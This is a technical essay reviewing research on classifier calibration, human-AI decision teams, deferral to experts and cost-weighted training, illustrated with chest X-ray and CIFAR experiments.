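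The experiment supports their explanation of the rising curve, but the network trained on the cosine loss still made confident errors, which were just penalized less. I also doubt that the errors were few, since the networks separated the sexes only modestly better than chance on this data set. Someone who counts errors could reasonably use the bounded curve to decide when to stop training, but anyone who relies on the probabilities would lose the only signal that the probabilities had gone wrong.

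### Temperature scaling changes only what the model reports

Developers usually write the multiplier in temperature scaling as 1/T, where T is the temperature. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, label k gets the probability

exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A temperature (T) above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. On the chicken photo, T = 2 lowers confidence from 69% to 52%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 90%. The scores keep their order, so the top label can't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property for every input. Temperature scaling can still change decisions that depend on a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every scan above 20%, which matters when some errors are worse than others.

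More flexible adjustments can do worse. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which recombines all the scores. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to 5,000 images. This raised the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%.

Developers choose the temperature T by minimising the average cross-entropy on held-out examples. The loss that caused the overconfidence can also repair it, because only one number is now adjustable and the held-out examples include errors, on which excess confidence raises the loss. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best T, the average loss equals the loss that would be expected if the model's probabilities were true. A single error in the held-out set is enough to guarantee that there is one best temperature. If the set contains no errors, which can happen by luck when it is small, the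 best temperature is zero. Every answer then becomes 100% confident, repeating the runaway confidence from training. One safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

### Three losses that change what the model learns

The other repairs act during training. They alter the updates to the weights, so they can change the answers as well as the probabilities.

**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct label's probability p grows:

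loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p.

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the gradient from an example at p = 0.9 is only 3% as large as it would be under cross-entropy, while the gradient from one at p = 0.1 is 22% larger. Enlarging scores that are already good therefore reduces the loss much less. Mukhoti and colleagues trained four ResNets on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and three with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. Late in training, the test cross-entropy rose markedly for the cross-entropy network but stayed low for the focal-loss networks. The focal-loss networks were also less confident when they were right.

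**Label smoothing** keeps the cross-entropy but changes the target. Instead of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, the target becomes

1 − ε + ε/C for the correct label and ε/C for each other label,

where C is the number of labels. With ε = 0.1 and ten labels, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The best gap between the correct score and the others is then ln 91, about 4.5, so enlarging the scores beyond that raises the training loss. The amount of smoothing is the same for every image, whether the model is too sure of it or not sure enough. *FedLAS*, a 2026 method, *FedLAS* (2026), adjusts it image by image for that reason.

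**Expectation loss** is 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Battash, Hazan and Wolf (2022), in *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms*, arrived at it after tracking the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images through the last 20 epochs of a 90-epoch training run.

| State at epoch 70 | Images | Right at epoch 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,766 | 6,482 (95.8%) |
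| Wrong, correct label above 0.2 | 611 | 235 (38.5%) |
| Wrong, correct label below 0.2 | 2,623 | 88 (3.4%) |

Most of the corrections came from near misses, although there were four times as many bad misses. Yet cross-entropy has its largest gradients on bad misses. Its gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label, so it is 0.95 when p is 0.05. The expectation loss has a gradient of size p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 in that case and largest at p = 0.5, where the answer is most likely to change.

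Training with the expectation loss is slow at the start, when the network gives most correct labels a low probability p, so Battash and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy as α(−ln p) + β(1 − p). They began with equal weights and increased the share of the expectation loss over six equal phases, using it alone in the last. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points in all seven networks they tried. A 50-layer ResNet, for example, went from 75.74% to 76.35%. On CIFAR-100, some gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

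I find the ImageNet results more persuasive than the count that inspired them. The model isn't trained on test images, so the count shows that hard test images tend to stay wrong, not that effort spent on hard training images is wasted. The method is also designed to stop fitting the hardest examples. That suits users who count all errors equally, but it could hurt users whose important cases are the hard ones.

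#### What each loss does to an uncertain case

None of these replacements is a proper scoring rule for the original labels. The last column shows the output with the lowest expected loss for an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. Comparing that output with 70% shows whether each replacement leads to probabilities that are too high or too low.

| Training loss | Loss on one example | Best output for the email |
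|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p | 0.70 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − p)² ln p | 0.58 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | cross-entropy with targets 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy plus expectation loss | −ln p + (1 − p) | 0.77 |
| Expectation loss alone | 1 − p | 1.00 |
| Cosine loss | 1 + cos(πp) | 1.00 |

Every output gives the answer "spam", but focal loss and label smoothing favour underconfidence. They can still improve calibration in practice, because the underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting the training set. The expectation loss favours certainty. It equals the chance of an error when the model samples its answer from its predicted probabilities, a measure that d'Eon and colleagues criticised for rewarding exaggeration.

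Researchers disagree about whether changing the loss still helps calibration once developers apply temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues got their best-calibrated models by combining focal loss with temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and co-authors in which changing the loss improved calibration before post-processing but not after. For a developer who wants only better probabilities, temperature scaling is the sensible first step because it needs no retraining and can't reduce accuracy.

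### Many current models are underconfident

The 2017 pattern of overconfidence no longer describes all leading image models. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older model, so the more accurate model was then also better calibrated.

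Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but training methods that discourage certainty are a plausible one. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), accuracy exceeded average confidence by 13 to 18 percentage points in four training runs. All four used label smoothing together with mixup and CutMix, which blend pairs of images and their labels. That paper did not test the methods separately either. Milder underconfidence appears in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain scans. There, an average temperature of 0.62 cut the calibration error from about 7% to 2%, a correction that a rule against temperatures below 1 would have prevented.

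Networks still become overconfident when they train many times on a limited data set. According to Berta and colleagues, large models, including language models, are often well calibrated when they see their training data once, but tend to lose this calibration in fine-tuning. A small CIFAR-10 network in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reached its lowest validation loss around epochs 4 to 6. The loss then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell only from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9. As in 2017, the loss worsened without a matching drop in accuracy, although this time accuracy did not improve. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 99.999% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and calls such networks overconfident. The median alone doesn't establish overconfidence, because a calibrated model could be nearly certain about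 the easier half of its images.

#### When the images change

A temperature fitted on one kind of image can worsen calibration on another. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to artificially corrupted copies. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. This is probably because corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence. EVA's initial underconfidence had partly offset this effect until scaling removed it.

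*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that a temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean images, cut the calibration error on those images from 9.0% to 0.2% but raised it from 65.0% to 75.6% on very dark images.

Scaling is also of limited use when a model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested the confidence that MedGemma and Gemma 3 output as text when classifying images of bowel tissue. For both models, the search for a temperature reached its upper limit of 200, which nearly erases the differences between the confidences. Scaling reduced the calibration errors from 55.3% to 10.6% and from 53.5% to 14.6%, respectively, but the scaled confidences were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

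## Advice to a person who checks the doubtful answers

When a person reads a classifier's advice before deciding, the stated confidence affects how much work the person does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a simple version in which the person sees the recommended label and the confidence, then either accepts the label or solves the case alone. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the joint payoff of person and model, instead of minimising the average cross-entropy.

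### The payoffs and the threshold

| What the person does | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Solves the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β is the penalty for a mistake, which is at least 1, and λ is the amount deducted from the payoff for the person's time and effort. The person is right with the same probability, a, on every case they solve. They treat the model's confidence, s, as the probability that it is right, and choose the option with the higher expected payoff.

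Accepting is worth s − (1 − s)β, or (1 + β)s − β. Solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. The person therefore accepts whenever s is at least

c = a − λ/(1 + β).

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold c is 0.75. This person never makes mistakes, but still accepts advice that has a 25% chance of being wrong, because checking subtracts half the value of a right answer. Working alone, they would score 0.5 per case. If the penalty for a mistake is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.92. If the penalty stays at 1 but the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.55.

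### How a less accurate classifier can help more

Bansal and colleagues illustrate their argument with a diagram in which a straight line has to separate points of two colours, grouped in equal-sized clusters. Points near the line get low confidence, so the person solves every case in a band on either side of it. Training on cross-entropy gives a line that classifies cluster A correctly but leaves it inside the band. A second line is less accurate and misclassifies another cluster, B, but it moves A out of the band.

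With the payoffs above, the second line raises the payoff on each point in A from 0.5 to 1. Misclassifying B doesn't lower the payoff if B lies in the band, because the person ignores the advice there. Cross-entropy still penalises those errors.

A more flexible model doesn't always remove the conflict, though it might classify both clusters confidently. Bansal and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a distribution like the one in the diagram, a data set they call Scenario1, and trained a small neural network on it. With cross-entropy, the network classified essentially every test point correctly and the team earned 0.854 per case, which implies the person was still checking about 29% of the cases. Training for the team's payoff instead lowered the network's accuracy to 90% but raised the payoff to 0.911.

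### Results on six data sets

Besides Scenario1, Bansal and colleagues used another artificial data set, Moons, and four real ones for predicting credit risk (German and FICO), repeat offending (Recidivism) and death in hospital (MIMIC). They trained linear models and neural networks with two small hidden layers, and averaged the results over 50 splits into training and test examples.

They measured the team's payoff in two ways. Empirical utility applies the payoff table to the decisions actually made. Expected utility, the training objective, replaces the outcome of an accepted recommendation with the probability p that the model gave to the correct label. With the payoffs above, it is 2p − 1 if the person accepts and 0.5 if they solve the case themselves. The table gives the linear models' results after cross-entropy training and, in brackets, how much team training changed them.

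| Data | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 0.729 (−0.247) | 0.487 (+0.013) | 0.575 (−0.075) |
| German | 0.754 (−0.015) | 0.529 (0) | 0.594 (−0.019) |
| MIMIC | 0.881 (−0.004) | 0.694 (+0.066) | 0.800 (−0.035) |
| Recidivism | 0.669 (−0.170) | 0.485 (+0.015) | 0.520 (−0.020) |
| Moons | 0.885 (−0.020) | 0.687 (+0.079) | 0.790 (−0.006) |
| Scenario1 | 0.858 (−0.165) | 0.524 (+0.102) | 0.593 (+0.061) |

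In the paper's text, expected utility on Scenario1 rises from 0.524 to 0.606, a gain of 0.082. Three of its tables give a gain of 0.102, which would make the final value 0.626, so the figure in the text is probably an error.

Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations of data and model, but empirical utility rose in only three, all on artificial data. On the four real data sets, empirical utility fell for both the linear models and the networks, so the team made worse decisions or did more checking than with the ordinary model.

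The problem is clearest on FICO. After team training, the linear model was always uncertain and left every case to the person, for a payoff of exactly 0.5. Bansal and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because the original model's expected utility was 0.487, lower than the 0.5 a person earns alone. But the original model's empirical utility was 0.575, so it was helping in actual outcomes, and the new objective removed that help. The same happened on Recidivism, where the payoff fell from 0.520 to 0.500.

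### Why the objective and the outcomes disagree

Training might have stopped at a poor solution. To test this, Bansal and colleagues reduced the data sets to two features each and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Expected utility rose on all six data sets, by 0.016 to 0.121, but empirical utility still fell on five. When they searched for the highest empirical utility instead, empirical utility rose on four of the six test sets. So better classifiers existed for at least those four, but maximising expected utility found one only on Scenario1.

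Models C and D from the ten-photograph example show how the two measures can conflict. C is 99.9% confident on every photograph and wrong on one. D is 90% confident in its eight correct answers and 60% confident in its two wrong ones, which the person catches.

| Model | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.798 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.740 | 0.9 |

D is better for the person, but C ranks first on expected utility because that measure gives credit for confidence above the threshold. The person gains nothing from that extra confidence, since an accepted correct answer earns 1 whether the model's confidence is 76% or 99.9%.

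On accepted answers, expected utility is a rescaled version of the expectation loss, 1 − p, which favours certainty. Suppose the top label has an 80% chance of being right. An honest report of 80% has an expected utility of 0.36, an exaggerated 100% has 0.6, and a report of 50%, which leaves the case to the person, has 0.5. Yet a person who accepts the honest advice would earn 0.6 on average. The objective therefore scores withholding good advice higher than giving it honestly, which may be part of what happened on FICO. This calculation suggests that expected utility discourages calibrated probabilities, although Bansal and colleagues say it encourages them.

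#### The flat region

Expected utility is also hard to optimise by gradient descent. With two labels and a threshold of 0.75, expected utility stays at 0.5 for every value of p between 0.25 and 0.75. A randomly initialised classifier is uncertain about most examples, so small changes to its weights leave the objective unchanged, and training doesn't start. Bansal and colleagues had to begin from a model already trained on cross-entropy. Even then, an example that enters the flat region no longer affects the updates. They also tried a loss that equals cross-entropy on accepted answers and is constant elsewhere, but it improved empirical utility only marginally at best.

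The gains in expected utility depended on the task. On FICO, the linear model gained 0.133 when the person was right 80% of the time, but only 0.013 when the person was always right. On MIMIC, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero as the penalty for a mistake rose from 1 to 5. When checking is reliable and mistakes are heavily penalized, advice can save work in only a few cases.

### Letting the model abstain

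With selective classification, the system rather than the person decides which answers to check. The model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of examples it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those examples. Raising the threshold usually raises selective accuracy. Developers can apply this method to a model trained in the ordinary way.

Checking only the doubtful answers can also hide a problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this on five sets of images and text. The paper groups examples by their correct label and a feature that is misleadingly associated with it. For example, many patients with fluid around the lungs have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

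Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, having the model answer only half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, where the models identified hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means an even chance between two labels and 1 means about 88%. Abstaining removes the examples with margins near zero. If the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 31% of the group. Answering only when confidence is at least 1 lowers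 its accuracy to 18%. If the mean is +1 instead, the same rule raises accuracy from 84% to 96%.

The worst groups also did worse than they would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread across the groups at random, so abstention was adding to the disparity. Training to minimize the worst group's loss largely fixed this, but it requires group labels during training.

In Bansal and colleagues' setup, a person who checks the doubtful answers would accept the confident errors. Those errors could be concentrated in one group, and a good average payoff would not show it.

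### Learning to defer

A fixed confidence threshold ignores the possibility that the person is better at some cases than at others. Bansal and colleagues' rule can be rewritten so that the person solves a case when

1 − s > (1 − a) + λ/(1 + β).

The left side is the model's chance of error, and the right side is the person's chance of error plus a penalty for their effort. Learning to defer replaces the constant a with the person's accuracy on each kind of case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) studies a version with several experts, each with a known consultation fee. The best rule sends each case to the expert whose expected error penalty plus fee is lowest.

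As with ordinary classification, developers can't train directly on the number of errors the combined system makes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) instead generalises cross-entropy by adding "defer" to the list of labels. On each training example, the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, plus −ln of the probability given to "defer" if the person got that example right. This loss is consistent, which means that minimising it also minimises the system's error.

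That guarantee assumes a sufficiently flexible model. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), research in 2023 showed that minimising this loss is not guaranteed to find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when a limited family of models contains one. Later losses offer both guarantees, at least when the cost of deferring is only the expert's error.

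#### Deferral changes the person's decisions

All of these methods need an estimate of how well the person will do on the deferred cases. Evaluations typically use the decisions people made without AI, but in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that people decide differently when a system tells them it is abstaining. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. On the conditions the system had marked as potentially harmful to predict, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the system's predictions, which were mostly incorrect, lowered this to 50%.

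Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then withheld needed treatment more often than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed that the message didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. The experimenters used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would probably do worse.

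The mix of deferred cases can also affect how accurately a person checks them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training examples. With a target of deferring 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 deferred images of galaxies. Those who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than those who saw a balanced set, probably because they expected a more even mix and doubted their own judgement after a long run of the same answer.

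### How people use stated confidence

The threshold rule assumes that people accept confident advice, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that they often overrule it. Participants judged whether statements were true, with help from calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. When the AI's probability that a statement was true was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. When the probability was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone could only guess.

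| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People who always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

The best arrangement is close to Bansal and colleagues' rule when the person's effort isn't counted. The threshold c then equals the person's accuracy a, and the model's answer stands wherever its confidence is higher than that. Here, though, the system enforces the rule. People failed to follow it mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely.

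A better model leaves fewer statements for people to check. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, would cut the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%. The best arrangement would then beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

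With practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's biased confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants used an AI's reported confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and received feedback after each of 50 trials. Their accuracy rose to 86–88% whether the confidence was unbiased, too high or too low. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. People rarely get such prompt feedback outside the laboratory, so these results are a weak reason to leave a miscalibrated model unrepaired.

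Other findings on whether displaying confidence helps are mixed:

- *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence levels made people agree with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.
- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that stated confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the person's own confidence mattered. People adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure, although this analysis covered only 27 people.

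Even people who respond to confidence as intended may not make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which users accepted confident advice more often. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This result contradicts the assumption that the person is equally accurate on every case.

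Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, trained a model to advise a less idealised person. This person keeps their own answer when confident. When unsure, they may follow the AI, but they are less likely to do so the more often it contradicts them on cases where they feel confident. The task was to recognise dog breeds and everyday objects. Simulated people, based on real people's answers, made the final decisions.

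| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialised models, the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The team-trained model was 4.9 percentage points less accurate alone but improved the final decisions by 1.8 points. This result measures actual decisions rather than expected utilities, so it supports Bansal and colleagues' central claim better than most of their own results do. However, it applies only to simulated people and to models whose training stopped early to leave room for human help. The pair of specialised models did better still, but it was more accurate without the person, so if the person's involvement is optional, it is best used without them.

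## Chest X-rays and errors of unequal cost

Bansal and colleagues penalized every mistake equally. But a false alarm for pneumonia inconveniences the patient, while a missed case can be fatal. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that the natural remedy, training with a loss that penalizes missed cases far more than false alarms, can produce a worse model, even when the model is judged by that same loss.

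### The threshold for raising an alarm

Suppose a missed pneumonia costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio Autor and colleagues use. If an X-ray has a probability q of showing pneumonia, ignoring it has an expected cost of 99q and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when q is above 0.01. For other costs, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the threshold as

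cost of a false alarm / (cost of a missed case + cost of a false alarm).

A doctor who considers a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag an X-ray with a 5% chance of pneumonia, even though it probably shows none. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

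To account for some errors being worse than others, a developer can train with ordinary cross-entropy and then lower the threshold to 0.01. The alternative is class weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a number that depends on its correct label. Elkan recommended the first method in 2001, after arguing that changing the balance of the training examples has little effect on decision trees and simple Bayesian classifiers. Class weighting is still used. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, some training runs gave larger weights to rarer types of tissue.

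### What a weighted model should report

With a weight of w on pneumonia and 1 on its absence, a model that reports a probability p has an expected loss of

−wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope with respect to p is zero when wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

The best report is the true probability times its weight, rescaled so that the two reports add up to 1. For w = 99 and q = 0.05, it is 4.95/5.90, or 0.84.

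| True probability of pneumonia | Best report with weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions. A true probability of 0.01 is reported as 0.5, so choosing the label with the higher reported probability flags exactly the X-rays whose true probability is above 0.01.

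With more than two labels, the best report for label k is

w_k q_k / Σⱼ w_j q_j.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) derives an equivalent result for weights that vary between examples. A developer can also recover ordinary probabilities from a weighted model by dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling, which turns 0.84 back into 0.05.

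Autor and colleagues extend the formula to cases where the harm from an error depends on both the correct answer and the wrong one given. For instance, confusing two diseases with the same treatment may do little harm. In these cases, the best report for each label is the expected utility of choosing it, divided by the sum of the expected utilities of all the labels.

### Weighted training against later adjustment

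Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR photographs. For weighted training, they trained the network to minimise class-weighted cross-entropy. For what they call ex post weighting, they trained it to minimise ordinary cross-entropy, then applied the formula above to its probabilities. They scored both networks on new images with the class-weighted loss, which only the first had been trained on.

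The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images with machine-generated labels for 14 diseases. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, including "no finding", and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. They trained a 121-layer DenseNet, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs. In separate experiments, they gave one of four conditions 99 times the weight of every other label. Another experiment weighted each label by the inverse of its frequency, which makes the model predict as if all labels were equally common.

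For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and put the weight of 99 on the hardest category in each dataset, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran every experiment five times and scaled the weights so that a model that outputs only the base rates would start with the same loss under both methods.

The table gives the average of the best results from the five runs. Classification utility is the average weight earned by correct answers, so higher is better.

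| Label with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
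| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven settings. In every setting except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower on average. The figures in the table come from whichever epoch did best on the test images, which a developer could not know in advance, but the pneumonia result doesn't depend on that choice because the loss was lower at every epoch of every run.

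The effect on decisions was weaker. Average utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and rose by only 0.001 for cats. Autor and colleagues expected this, because many changes in probability leave the final answer unchanged.

The adjustment is essential. On the pneumonia task, unweighted training without it had a higher weighted loss than weighted training. A developer who compared only those two would reasonably conclude that class weights help.

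#### Internal and external alignment

Autor and colleagues use these results to define two kinds of alignment. A loss function is externally aligned if training with it produces a model that, combined with a decision rule, maximises the user's expected utility. It is internally aligned if training with it produces the model with the lowest value of that loss. The weighted loss is therefore not internally aligned if the adjusted model has a lower weighted loss than the model trained with weights, and it is not externally aligned if the adjusted model gives the user higher utility.

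By the averages above, weighted training failed the internal test in all seven settings and the external test in five. Autor and colleagues compare internal and external alignment to inner and outer alignment in the Alignment Forum debate, but the meanings differ because internal alignment doesn't require the trained model to have a goal of its own.

### Choosing an answer and learning from the image

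Autor and colleagues explain the failure by separating choosing, which turns a probability into a report, from learning, which extracts information from the image so that the probabilities differ between sick and healthy patients. They describe both in terms of incentives, but say a network need not carry them out separately. As the formula shows, weighting sets the choosing task correctly. But it also changes how much the loss falls when the network learns something.

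Suppose a network can only tell that a group of X-rays has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and then learns a feature that splits the group into two halves, with chances of 20% and 80%. Ordinary cross-entropy, which gives each class a weight of 1, falls from 0.693 to 0.500. Now suppose pneumonia cases have 99 times the weight of healthy ones, with the two weights still adding up to 2. The prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.99 before the split, and 0.96 for one half and 0.997 for the other afterwards, so the loss barely changes.

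| What the network learns | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% group splits into 20% and 80% | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| A 1% group splits into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

The weighted loss rewards the first discovery about one twenty-third as much. Autor and colleagues argue that this flattening, across most of the range of probabilities, weakens the signal for gradient descent. They say that multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because developers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

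This argument is incomplete, however. A doctor with 99-to-1 costs would flag an X-ray at both 20% and 80%, so the weighted loss appropriately gives little credit for telling them apart. The distinction in the second row does change the doctor's decision, and the weighted loss gives slightly more credit for it than the ordinary loss does. The flattening does harm only if a network has to learn coarse distinctions before it can learn fine ones. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could provide better incentives where the early stages of learning are very easy.

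The theory is limited in what it can prove because weighted training minimises the same kind of loss used to compare the methods. If it found the best possible model for new images, no other method could beat it. The result must therefore come from how gradient descent searches, the limited number of training images, or both.

Overfitting is a plausible part of the explanation. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 X-rays, which a deep network can easily memorise. With a weight of 99, these X-rays accounted for about 23% of the total weight. In CIFAR-10, cats are a tenth of the images, so the same weight would give them 92% of the total.

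Autor and colleagues consider the related statistical explanation that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is uniform. They object that unweighted training would then do better even without adjustment, which they did not find. But unadjusted probabilities would score badly on a weighted loss no matter how much the network had learned, so this objection doesn't rule out overfitting.

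### How far the result extends

All of these experiments use more than two labels. Autor and colleagues cite earlier work by three of them on a two-label version of the pneumonia task, which found a statistically significant but small effect. They suggest the problem grows with the number of labels. A hospital that wants only a yes or no for pneumonia should therefore expect less benefit from switching methods than the 7% in the table.

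The ratio of 99 to 1 is also an assumption, and probably an extreme one. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, inferred from radiologists' decisions that they treat a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm. On average they treated it as about 6.7 times as bad, according to Autor's (2026) lecture *Roy Models Part 2*, and four fifths of the radiologists fell between 5.6 and 7.9. At a ratio of 6.7, the threshold for flagging an X-ray is 13% instead of 1%, and the best report for a true probability of 0.05 is only 0.26. These milder weights would flatten the loss much less. Apart from the inverse-frequency weights, Autor and colleagues tested only 99 to 1, so their results do not show how much harm a ratio of 6.7 would do.

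#### Models too simple to fit the data

Weighting has a clear advantage over changing the threshold when the model can't represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, changing the threshold is optimal if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best model depends on the costs, and changing the threshold of the best model for one set of costs generally doesn't produce the best model for another.

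Their example has two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one wider than it is tall and the other taller than it is wide. The ideal boundary between them is a curve, but the classifier can draw only a straight line. Changing the threshold slides this line without turning it, but the best line turns by 90 degrees as the costs move from one extreme to the other. A developer has to retrain with the new costs to find it. Dmochowski and colleagues conclude that weighting is generally the better technique. Autor and colleagues found the opposite with much more flexible models.

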